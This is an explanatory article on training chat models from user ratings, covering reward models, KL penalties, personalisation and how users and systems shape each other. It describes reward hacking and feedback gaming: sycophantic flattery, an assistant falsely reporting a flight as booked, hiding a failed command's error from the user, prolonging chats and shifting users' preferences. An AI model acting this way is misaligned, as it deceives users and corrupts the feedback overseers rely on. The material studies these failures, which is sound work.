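# Learning from user ratings in personalised chat: how users and models shape each other, and whether the reward can be gamed

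## How does a chat system learn from its users' ratings?

A chat system such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece, each time choosing among likely continuations. Its makers first train the model on a vast body of text, then adjust it so that its replies suit the people who talk to it. Much of that adjustment relies on human judgement, which at first came from paid workers. Some companies now also use ratings from their users, who press a thumbs-up, leave a heart or score how interesting a reply was. The company uses these ratings in further training, and the next version of the system produces more replies like those users rated highly.

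Users also learn what the system is good for, how to ask, and when a rating is worth the effort. The model therefore learns from people whose expectations it has helped to form. A reply can get a high rating without helping anyone, and the rating alone does not show whether it helped.

### One reply through the loop

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply they like and pick a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used these hearts to train its chatbot. The log stores each reply with the user's request and up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and labels it 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't. The 0 is a weak label because users put hearts on only about 0.1 per cent of messages, so nearly every good reply gets the same 0 as a reply that annoyed the user or one they read and forgot.

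The next step is to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the rating a reply would receive. It is necessary because users rate only the replies they saw, while the system must compare many replies that nobody has seen. Han and colleagues took a fairly small language model, replaced its text output with a single score and trained it on a million labelled replies. They raised the share of hearted replies in that set to ten per cent because the original rate, one in a thousand, would have left the model few examples to learn from. Its scores therefore overstate the real chance of a heart, but this does no harm as long as better-liked replies still score higher.

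Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, the model's rule for choosing replies. The policy writes four replies to a prompt from real traffic, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the highest-scoring reply more likely. Meta ran roughly 10,000 of these steps, with 128 examples in each. Over that many steps, the model can learn to overuse a phrase that reliably raises the score a little.

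The same training also rewarded helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the heart predictor had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) similarly describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of several reward signals used to train ChatGPT.

Before a full release, the company usually runs an A/B test, which randomly gives users one of two versions and compares the results. People rate the new replies, and the cycle starts again. It must repeat because reward models quickly become less accurate on new conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model behind Meta's AI characters. One of the reward models, built on data up to late September 2024, picked the reply that annotators preferred 72.5 per cent of the time on its latest batch of conversations. On October's batch,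 its accuracy was 57.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Users in place of annotators

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, shows the older practice most clearly. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine replies. Any two contractors agreed about 73 per cent of the time. The contractors had not written the prompts, though, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that they could misread what the user had wanted.

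A user who asks for a birthday message knows what she wanted, and her rating costs the company nothing. But she rates rarely, gives only a yes or a no, sees one reply where an annotator might compare nine, and has no instructions about what a heart should mean. The reply is also for her, so it can please or comfort her in a way it could never please a contractor working through a queue. The policy has no information about an annotator, but a user has a conversation history and perhaps a stored profile, from which the policy can learn what kind of reply pleases what kind of person.

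Developers have good reasons to want user ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) warns against using them carelessly, but acknowledges that the data is free and allows continuous training, that satisfied users are good for business, and that ratings could help fit replies to the individual. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for this kind of personalisation. If 60 per cent of annotators like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful caveats, training on the average produces a direct model, and the minority always gets a style it doesn't prefer. Ratings also alert developers to problems, since in OpenAI's experience a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

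Users are the authority on the tone, length and level of detail they want, which an annotator can only guess. The case for relying on users' ratings is weaker when they cannot check what they are rating, such as a diagnosis, a legal claim or a report that a task is done. A trained annotator with time and a reference book may then be a better judge of the users' interests.

### Comparisons, thumbs and the KL penalty

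Rankings suit training because they break down into pairs. For a prompt $x$, let $y_w$ be the reply that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent; a lead of one point gives 73. Training adjusts $r$ until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Only differences count, so nobody has to say how good a reply is in absolute terms.

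A thumbs-down rates a single reply, with no second reply to compare it with. Meta's yes-or-no predictor is one way to handle this. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes another, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, named after the two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO needs no separate reward model, and each reply in its data is labelled either desirable or undesirable. The method measures how much likelier the new policy makes that reply than the old one did, and compares this with a rough estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall. A desirable reply counts as a gain when its probability has risen by more than the drift. A blunt change also raises the drift and so makes no progress, which means the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good replies.

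KTO also largely ignores examples that are very far from what the policy currently does. This protects it from mistaken ratings, but it may also ignore correct feedback that is hard to learn. In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), KTO matched or beat DPO, a standard method that trains directly on pairs. With one 7-billion-parameter model, it stayed ahead even after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90 per cent of the desirable replies. However, most of their data came from existing comparison sets that they had split into single replies. Ratings from a live product, where most users never leave one, are messier.

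Whichever signal they use, developers usually keep the policy close to where it started. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already added a charge for moving away, the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

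Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model it started from, and both averages are over the policy's own replies. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the policy now gives some reply ten times as often as the reference model did, the logarithm is about 2.3, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the reply needs 0.23 extra points of reward to offset the penalty.

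The best policy under this rule multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If a reply scores 0.2 points above a rival, its probability relative to the rival's rises by a factor of about 7.4 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1.5 at $\beta = 0.5$. The penalty depends on how far the policy moves from the reference model, not on whether the change is an improvement. Making a compliment more likely therefore incurs little penalty if the reference model already gave it occasionally, whether or not the user deserved it.

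### What the signals measure

A user rating is an explicit judgement by the person using the system. An interest rating is a user rating of how interesting or engaging the reply was. Companies also infer approval from users' behaviour (an engagement signal) and from what they type next.

| Signal | Typical form | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General user rating | Thumbs, heart, score | The user's verdict on the spot | Faults she cannot see; everyone who stays silent |
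| Interest rating | Score for how interesting the reply was | Enjoyment and attention | Whether the reply was right or helped |
| Engagement signal | Carrying on the chat, returning next day | That the user stayed | Why: pleasure, habit or an unsolved problem |
| Next message | Correction, complaint, thanks | What the user wanted changed | Satisfied users who just leave |

Which explicit rating a system learns from also matters. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with users coming back. When a new user's share of hearted replies was ten percentage points higher, the odds of that user still being active in the second week were 8 per cent higher, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who like a product may both give more hearts and return more often. Hearts were also concentrated in companionable chats, recommendations and personal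 writing, often as a warm goodbye. Nie and colleagues, on another team at Meta, tried hearts too but settled on thumbs-up and whether the user continued within ten minutes. They noticed that people seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it was right to ask one, and save it for the final answer.

Nie and colleagues had annotators rank pairs of replies by how engaging they were. This criterion is close to the purpose of a character that people talk to for fun, but it fits a question about the dose of a medicine less well, because the best reply may be dull.

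The user's next message is the most detailed feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5 per cent of the messages, the user tried again and gave some hint of what had been wrong, while only 1.25 per cent expressed praise. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train a model on such complaints. For example, a user asks for YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and objects. The method compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its original reply with and without the objection in view, then trains the model away from the words that the objection made less likely. It is hard to know how broadly to apply a complaint. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single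 message may call for several changes that hold under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

### Forms of personalisation

Personalisation means adapting replies to one user, and developers do it at three places in the system. The simplest is the prompt, where the system adds facts about the user to her question and leaves the model unchanged. *Recent Trends in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (Chen, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) found that research datasets describe a person in plain sentences, in a table of attributes such as age and location, or through an ID number linked to past messages. A memory feature creates such a description automatically and keeps it between sessions. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the products that have one. OpenAI has seen memory make flattery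 worse in some cases.

Developers can also personalise the reward model's scores. Jin and colleagues summarised each user's history in a short persona, generated 64 candidate replies to a request, and had a reward model score each reply using the persona. They then used the highest- and lowest-scoring replies as a training pair. With this method, a reply full of statistics scores well for a user who likes numbers but can score badly for another user. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) similarly uses one user's earlier interactions to write a readable prompt for the reward model.

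The deepest form gives each user some weights of her own, usually in a small LoRA adapter added to a shared model. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) report that one such adapter contains 4.19 million numbers. Their own method stores eight numbers per user, draws everything else from a shared pool, and did better on all 12 measures they reported. Much of a "private" adapter is evidently common to many users, since they also found that a small set of directions learned from some users' adapters captured 54 to 68 per cent of the changes in other users' adapters, against less than 1 per cent for random directions.

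### Proxies, and how a model can game them

Users need useful replies, meaning replies that serve their interests as they would judge them with full information and time to reflect. Logs do not record this usefulness, so developers optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The user's rating is one such proxy, and the reward model's prediction is in turn a proxy for the rating. Han and colleagues explicitly do not claim to optimise true satisfaction.

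Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose. Feedback gaming is reward hacking in which the model does this by influencing the rater through flattery, concealment or manipulation. Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the situation calls for correction or doubt.

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book a flight with a 35-minute connection at a huge airport, and remarks that 35 minutes is plenty. The booking tool returns an error that he cannot see. If the reward model wrongly favours long replies and the assistant adds three paragraphs about museums at his destination, it is reward hacking. The padding exploits the reward model's error, though the traveller may find it tiresome. If the assistant says it has booked the flight, and he gives a thumbs-up before learning the truth at check-in, it is feedback gaming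 by concealment. If it agrees that 35 minutes is plenty and admires how well he knows airports, it is being sycophantic. This flattery is also feedback gaming if the model learned it from the ratings of flattered users, but not if it picked up the habit from its pretraining text.

Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if a chat system can get good feedback from them by harmful means. Some of these users are gullible or lonely. But the traveller with the false booking is gameable only because he cannot see what the tool returned, and almost anyone would be gameable in his place.

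## What happens when the user and the system both learn?

The traveller who finds at check-in that he has no seat will ask for a booking reference next time, or stop using the assistant for flights. But the thumbs-up he gave when the assistant said his flight was booked is already in the training data, and the next version may be slightly more likely to announce bookings that don't exist.

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, describe such cases as coupled dynamical systems, in which each side's output is the other side's input. Each side has an internal state $x$, a rule $f$ that updates the state, and a rule $g$ that produces an observable output $y$. With $u$ for the user and $a$ for the AI system, and leaving out random noise,

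$$x^u_{t+1}=f^u(x^u_t,\,y^a_t),\qquad y^u_t=g^u(x^u_t,\,y^a_t),$$

$$x^a_{t+1}=f^a(x^a_t,\,y^u_{t-1}),\qquad y^a_t=g^a(x^a_t,\,y^u_{t-1}).$$

In a chat, $y^a$ is the reply and $y^u$ is whatever the user does next, including any rating. The user's state includes her trust, tastes and rating habits, and the system's state is its policy and its model of her. Ordinary training methods leave out $f^u$, the rule for how replies change the user's state.

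Dean and colleagues illustrate this with a bored viewer on a video site. At each step, her attention span $x_t$ halves and then rises by the quality $q$ of the latest video, so $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+q$. She watches for $q\,x_t$ minutes. At a constant quality of 1, her attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If the site doubles the quality, her watch time rises to 4 minutes at once, then to 6, 7 and eventually close to 8 as her attention span grows. A test that stopped after one video would record a third of the eventual gain.

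| Timescale | What the user adjusts | What the system adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Within a chat | Wording, follow-up questions, how much she reveals | Its picture of her, from the conversation so far |
| Between chats | Trust, how often she checks answers, whether she bothers to rate | Stored memory or profile |
| Over weeks and months | Tastes, expectations, what a reply must do to earn a thumbs-up | The policy and the reward model, at each round of training |

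The user sees the system's replies and sometimes learns, much later, how the advice turned out, but she doesn't see what the last round of training changed. The system's logs record her messages, ratings and return visits, but rarely the outcome of the advice.

What each side has learned about the other can therefore go out of date. A reward model trained on September's ratings predicts how September's users judged September's replies, and by October both the users and the replies may have changed. This may partly explain why the accuracy of Meta's reward model fell so fast, though new topics and new users would have the same effect. Likewise, a user who has learned from a blunt version of the system that "good plan" means the plan is good will read too much into the same words from a more agreeable version.

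### When both sides want the same thing

Two learners can still do well together if they share a goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, which depends on the state of the world $s$, the human's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$, and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a guess and updates it by watching her. The shared reward gives her a reason to teach the robot what she wants and the robot a reason to learn it.

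In one of their examples, the human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that takes this as a strong liking for paperclips makes 90 more, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that she values them almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on the items she makes herself but gains 3.2 on those the robot makes.

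Her best move depends on how the robot will interpret it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) models this by letting the human's strategy depend on the robot's current belief. A mismatch between how she acts and how the robot interprets her can lower the payoff. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, whenever the two share a payoff, a human who teaches a robot that takes her literally does better than a human who simply acts with a robot that expects to be taught. Most chat users are simply acting, so a developer who treats every missing heart as deliberate criticism mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching.

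In an assistance game, a rating is evidence about $\theta$. If the traveller gives a thumbs-up to a false booking, an assistant that shares his goal and has seen the error message can infer that his approval rests on a mistake, and it gains nothing from the mistake. A system whose reward is the rating itself is rewarded for the thumbs-up anyway. The assistance game is an idealisation, though. It assumes that the human knows what she wants, that this never changes, and that she is trying to help the robot find out, so it leaves out people who rate strategically or maliciously.

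*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies a less cooperative case, where the algorithm maximises engagement or approval and the user tries to steer it. The user decides deliberately whether to engage, but impulsively for how long. One example is a therapy chatbot with an affirming mode that keeps people talking and delays their progress. Suppose a user talks for 20 messages in that mode and for 10 in a more challenging one that would help her more. If she always accepts both, the chatbot gets more engagement by offering the affirming mode. To make the challenging mode more engaging on average, she has to refuse the affirming one more than half the time, bringing its average below 10 messages. Each time she refuses, she loses any comfort it would have given her.

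Refusing helps a user only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali proves that users who plan beyond a critical horizon can steer the algorithm towards their interests, while the rest end up serving its objective. Other users matter too, because the algorithm bases its first estimate of her on them. A small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click whose only benefit is to show disinterest, shortens the critical horizon considerably. The model assumes that the algorithm has already learned users' strategies and responds optimally, and that a user's interests stay fixed during a session.

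### Which of the user's preferences should count?

Suppose instead that the system can change what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might find that easing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up content, but her earlier self would be horrified by the result.

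The usual mathematical model of a decision-maker has states, actions and one reward function. In their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which the AI's actions can change. This state consists of the preferences, beliefs and emotions she uses to judge what happens. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can receive different rewards under different $\theta$.

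Another of their examples concerns Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. He scores the first one the system shows him at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who scores every further one at +100. If the system adds up the scores as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, zero after two and positive from the third, so its best policy over any period longer than two steps is to convert him. Yet before he is converted, Bob wants never to see such material, even if he were to become a believer. Once converted, he always wants to see it, so no policy is best by both sets of preferences.

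The developer must therefore choose whose scores to add up. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

| Standard | Preferences that judge each reply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those she has at that moment, $\theta_t$ | It can pay to make her easier to please |
| Final | Those she ends up with, $\theta_H$ | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | Those she started with, $\theta_0$ | Locks in old views; may still push her somewhere she hates |
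| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them; can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time | Those of the moment, provided they develop as they would have without the system | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | Those of the moment, counting only the next step | Some manipulation works in one step; the system is less capable |
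| Privileged | One chosen set, $\theta^*$ | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All she could come to have; each must rate the system at least as good as its absence | If they disagree, only doing nothing may pass |

The initial standard ignores users' later preferences, but it can still reward a system for influencing them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Judged by his present ambition, the best assistant coaxes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he is. The same standard would reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging a patient's unhealthy thought patterns if he endorsed them when training began. Retraining the reward model periodically may not help, because the patient may endorse those patterns again after the chatbot has reinforced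 them.

A shorter planning period rules out influence that takes many steps, as well as influence that lowers reward at first and can't make up the loss in time. But clickbait is rewarded immediately, and a system accounts for the resulting loss of trust only if it plans further ahead. Carroll and colleagues place standard training on human feedback closest to the final and myopic standards, because people rate a reply after it has affected them. Flattery can therefore earn a good rating by changing their judgement.

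The equations can't show whether a change in someone's preferences is for the better. If the system had talked Bob into a course of physiotherapy that he dreaded and later valued, the numbers would be the same, but the system would have been caring for him well. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers therefore need to know why a preference changed. A change that comes from thinking through more information deserves to be respected, while one that comes from tiredness or distraction may not. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and proposes measuring and limiting the system's effect on how preferences form. Fitting a system tightly to people's past preferences isn't a neutral alternative, because, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out, such a system becomes steadily more out of date as society changes.

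Usefulness is a privileged standard too, because it relies on the user's reflective judgement. It is easy to apply to the false booking, because no version of the traveller wants to miss his flight. It is much harder to apply when deciding how much comfort to give a grieving person. A developer who claims to know what that person would want on reflection is making a moral choice for them.

### A tipping point

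An example with invented numbers shows what can happen when users' tastes and the system change together. Suppose a chat system writes candid replies and agreeable ones. Candid replies have a usefulness of 0.8 and get a thumbs-up 55 per cent of the time. Agreeable replies have a usefulness of 0.5 and get a thumbs-up $50+20s$ per cent of the time, where $s$ is their share of all replies. This rate rises with $s$ because users grow used to agreeable replies. Training raises $s$ when agreeable replies get better ratings than candid ones and lowers it otherwise.

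The two kinds tie when $50+20s=55$, which gives $s=0.25$. Average approval $A$, in per cent, and average usefulness $U$ are

$$A(s)=55(1-s)+(50+20s)\,s=55-5s+20s^2,\qquad U(s)=0.8-0.3s.$$

| Agreeable share | Thumbs-up for agreeable replies | Average approval | Average usefulness | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 55% | 0.80 | Stays |
| 20% | 54% | 54.8% | 0.74 | Falls |
| 25% | 55% | 55% | 0.725 | Balanced |
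| 30% | 56% | 55.3% | 0.71 | Rises |
| 60% | 62% | 59.2% | 0.62 | Rises |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | Stays |

A system that starts with 20 per cent agreeable replies drifts back to candour, and one that starts with 30 per cent ends up wholly agreeable. Above the tipping point, approval climbs to 70 per cent while usefulness falls to 0.5. The developers' tests would be accurate throughout. Candid replies would win a comparison by 55 to 52 when the agreeable share is 10 per cent, and lose by 68 to 55 when it is 90 per cent. The result reverses because users' tastes change in between, so the candid system is better by their initial preferences and the agreeable one by their final preferences.

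The choice of reference model for the KL penalty also matters. If the reference moves with each round, the penalty does not limit the total change, even though each round's step looks modest. Suppose a thumbs-up counts as a reward of 1, $\beta$ is 0.1, and each round uses the previous version as its reference. A lead of one percentage point then multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by $e^{0.01/0.1}$, or about 1.1. Starting from 30 per cent, the agreeable share passes half in the fifth round and reaches 96 per cent in the eighth. If the developers kept the original model as the reference throughout, the share would settle near 34 per cent.

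All this depends on users coming to like agreeable replies more as they get more of them. In the closest experiment, ratings moved in the opposite direction. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to chat with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By altering the model's internal activations, they made some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points, both because people had tired of the warm versions and because they had come to like the cold ones more. People did not find the warm versions more helpful at any point in the study.

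Suppose people tire of agreeable replies in the same way, so that the thumbs-up rate for these replies is $60-20s$ per cent, where $s$ is their share of all replies. The two kinds still tie at a share of 25 per cent, but now a larger share lowers the ratings and training pushes it back, so the system settles at a quarter agreeable replies. Kirk and colleagues tested warmth, though, and a warm model can still disagree, so their result may not apply to agreeable replies. Other measures also moved differently from the ratings. Participants' sadness when conversations ended rose over the month, and rose faster with the warmer versions. A company that trained its model on users' wish to come back could reach a tipping point that it would not reach by training on ratings.

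On two measures, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy in model releases over time either. But Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

Beliefs, like tastes, can have a tipping point. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), one model and $N-1$ users all estimate the same unknown quantity. The model gives each user's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the model's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$. The users treat the model as an independent source, although its belief already includes theirs, so everyone counts the same evidence again on each pass. If $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is above 1, the repeated evidence outgrows the new measurements and the group becomes ever more confident in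 a false value; otherwise, the users find the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to exceed this threshold, though people probably give less weight to each individual belief in a larger group.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of this in WildChat. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some GPT releases and stayed lower. In other cases variety grew over time, perhaps because people found more uses for the models. A release changes many things at once, so the drops are weak evidence for the mechanism.

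### Training against a simulated user

Researchers have tried to build the user's side of the conversation into training, using language models to play the user. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, reward a model for finding out what kind of person it is talking to. In their main experiment the model is a teacher, and each simulated pupil prefers either stories or hands-on activities. After every turn a separate classifier, which doesn't change during training, estimates the pupil's type. On top of the usual reward for a good conversation, the teacher receives

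$$r_t=p_{t+1}(u^*)-p_t(u^*),$$

where $u^*$ is the pupil's true type and $p_t(u^*)$ is the probability the classifier gave it before the turn. If that probability goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.9, the teacher earns 0.3 and then 0.1. Further chat earns nothing unless it makes the classifier surer still. In theory a bonus of this form leaves the best policy unchanged and only makes it easier to find.

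With Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, the curious teacher beat the ordinary one on personalisation in 75 per cent of comparisons, but on conversation quality in only 40 per cent. A variant that rewards gains in the logarithm of the probability won 74 per cent on personalisation and 57.5 per cent on quality. Wan and colleagues report in their published abstract that quality held up, which is true of the variant but not of the plain version.

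Small changes to the reward also led to gaming. When Wan and colleagues rewarded the classifier's accuracy at every turn, instead of the gain in accuracy, the teacher learned to prolong lessons because each extra turn added to its reward. When they rewarded the classifier's confidence, whether or not it was correct, the teacher insisted on hands-on activities with pupils who had asked for stories. They attribute this "controlling behavior" to the teacher trying to convince the classifier that the pupil belongs to one type. A pupil who gives in is easier to predict, so a reward for confidence can rise even if the teacher hasn't understood the pupil.

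Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, train a chat model to keep a simulated user from leaving. The work comes partly from Tencent, the Chinese internet company. They fine-tuned a language model on conversations between players of an online game and its characters, so that it imitates a player's style and begins each message with a marker for continuing or ending the chat. From the probability $P_{\text{end}}$ that it will choose the ending marker, they compute the reward for the chat model's latest reply:

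$$r=1-p,\qquad p=\min(2\alpha P_{\text{end}},\,1).$$

At the start $\alpha$ is 1, so a 20 per cent chance that the user leaves gives a reward of 0.6, and a 50 per cent chance gives no reward and ends the chat. Training gives later rewards a weight of 0.7 and the immediate reward 0.3, which favours a question that may bore the user now but lead to a better topic.

In what Peng and colleagues call a game between two agents, only the chat model learns. They freeze the simulated user and raise $\alpha$ by 0.02 every ten training steps, up to 1.2 after 100 steps, whatever the chat model does. By then, a 20 per cent chance of leaving gives a reward of 0.52. A real user who had noticed a trick, such as a teasing question at the end of every reply, would become harder to fool with that trick in particular, whereas the simulated user becomes a little less patient with everything. The training method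 compares replies within a group and rescales their rewards, so multiplying every $p$ by the same amount doesn't change which replies it favours. The schedule can matter only by ending chats sooner or through the simulated user, which reads the earlier values of $p$. Adding it did lengthen the average chat, from 4.12 to 4.47 exchanges.

With the full method, simulated chats grew from 3.91 exchanges to 5.23. Five human testers, who didn't know which model they were using, also talked longer, for 4.95 exchanges against 4.53 with the model before reinforcement learning. But they rated the trained model's engagingness at 2.77 out of 4, against 2.79 before, while GPT-5's ratings of simulated chats rose from 3.70 to 3.82. Rewarding longer conversations made them longer, but the testers didn't enjoy them more. That may be harmless in a game character, but in an assistant the same reward would penalise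 any answer so complete that the user could leave.

### What real users notice

Unlike the simulated player, people can learn to recognise sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments by 54,014 people from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT, covering the second half of 2025. Some users recognised sycophancy by stock phrases of praise. Others tested for it by offering a business idea they knew to be bad or presenting their own work as somebody else's. Users also compared answers with those of other chatbots, earlier versions, search engines and books, or asked the same question with the opposite slant and saw the answer reverse.

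Their responses varied as much. About 8 per cent of the discussion concerned custom instructions to make the system more critical. Some people learned to ask questions that gave no hint of the answer they hoped for. Others skipped the compliments, moved to a competitor, or stopped using chatbots for anything personal. Noshin and colleagues found positive feeling in 9.96 per cent of the discussion and negative feeling in 9.46 per cent. Some of the people who welcomed the affirmation were dealing with trauma or isolation. These percentages are rough because they come from counting keywords. People who post about ChatGPT's behaviour are also more likely than most users to have noticed it.

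In experiments, whether people notice a chatbot's sycophancy depends on how strong it is. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than restrained ones, by 2.32 standard deviations. But in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), where participants solved problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot, 12 of the 24 saw no difference. None of those who did notice one mentioned that it had led them to rely on the chatbot too much. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) likewise found no significant difference between people's sycophancy ratings of personalised and standard chatbots, although at least half of each group gave a score at or above the middle of the scale. Users may therefore fail to correct subtle flattery that affects them.

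Users who notice that a chatbot is sycophantic may not mind. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that theirs gave the most useful advice.

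Developers see only part of what users learn, because skimming past compliments doesn't show up in the ratings and users who quit stop rating. Suppose 60 users approve of 70 per cent of replies and another 40, who dislike flattery, approve of 40 per cent. If all rate equally often, average approval is 58 per cent. If half of the second group leaves, average approval rises to 62.5 per cent, even though the system is still writing the same replies.

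## How can a rating rise while the answer gets worse?

Average approval can rise just because dissatisfied users leave, or because the replies have changed in ways that please people without helping them. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to do about a boiler that keeps losing pressure. She can immediately judge whether the answer is clear, addresses her question and sounds right, but she can't tell whether the valve it identifies is the faulty one or whether the repair will last the winter. Her rating also depends on things unrelated to usefulness, such as her mood, whether the answer agreed with her diagnosis, how friendly it was, and whether the rating buttons appeared just as the radiators came back on.

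Let $v$ be the quality she can judge, $h$ the quality hidden from her, $\hat h$ her guess at $h$, and $n$ everything irrelevant. As a rough sum,

$$\text{rating}=v+\hat h+n,\qquad \text{usefulness}=v+h,\qquad \text{rating}-\text{usefulness}=(\hat h-h)+n.$$

Real ratings don't add up this neatly, but in these equations the gap arises because usefulness depends on the hidden quality $h$, while the rating includes only her guess, $\hat h$. Suppose a confident wrong answer replaces a hesitant correct one, raising $\hat h$ from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowering $h$ from 0.3 to 0. The rating then rises by 0.2 while usefulness falls by 0.3.

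*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people see only part of what an AI system did. In its model, a person compares two pieces of work by estimating the value of each from what she saw and what she believes about the rest. Standard training treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so the best policy under the learned reward is the one whose work looks best to her. In one example, an assistant is installing graphics drivers when a command fails, and it can send the error message to a place where the user will never see it. A screen without errors might mean that the assistant changed nothing or that it hid a failure. If the user interprets that screen optimistically, training rewards hiding the message.

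Assuming that what happened fully determines what the person sees, Lang and colleagues prove that if such a policy falls short of the best one, it must show at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, where the policy's work looks better than it is, and does so more often than the best policy's work would. The other is overjustification, where the system makes the result worse in order to make a good impression, for instance by cluttering the screen with logs to prove that it was busy. The gap closes only if the person is an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the policy behaves and so discounts a clean screen by the right amount.

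### Where the effort goes

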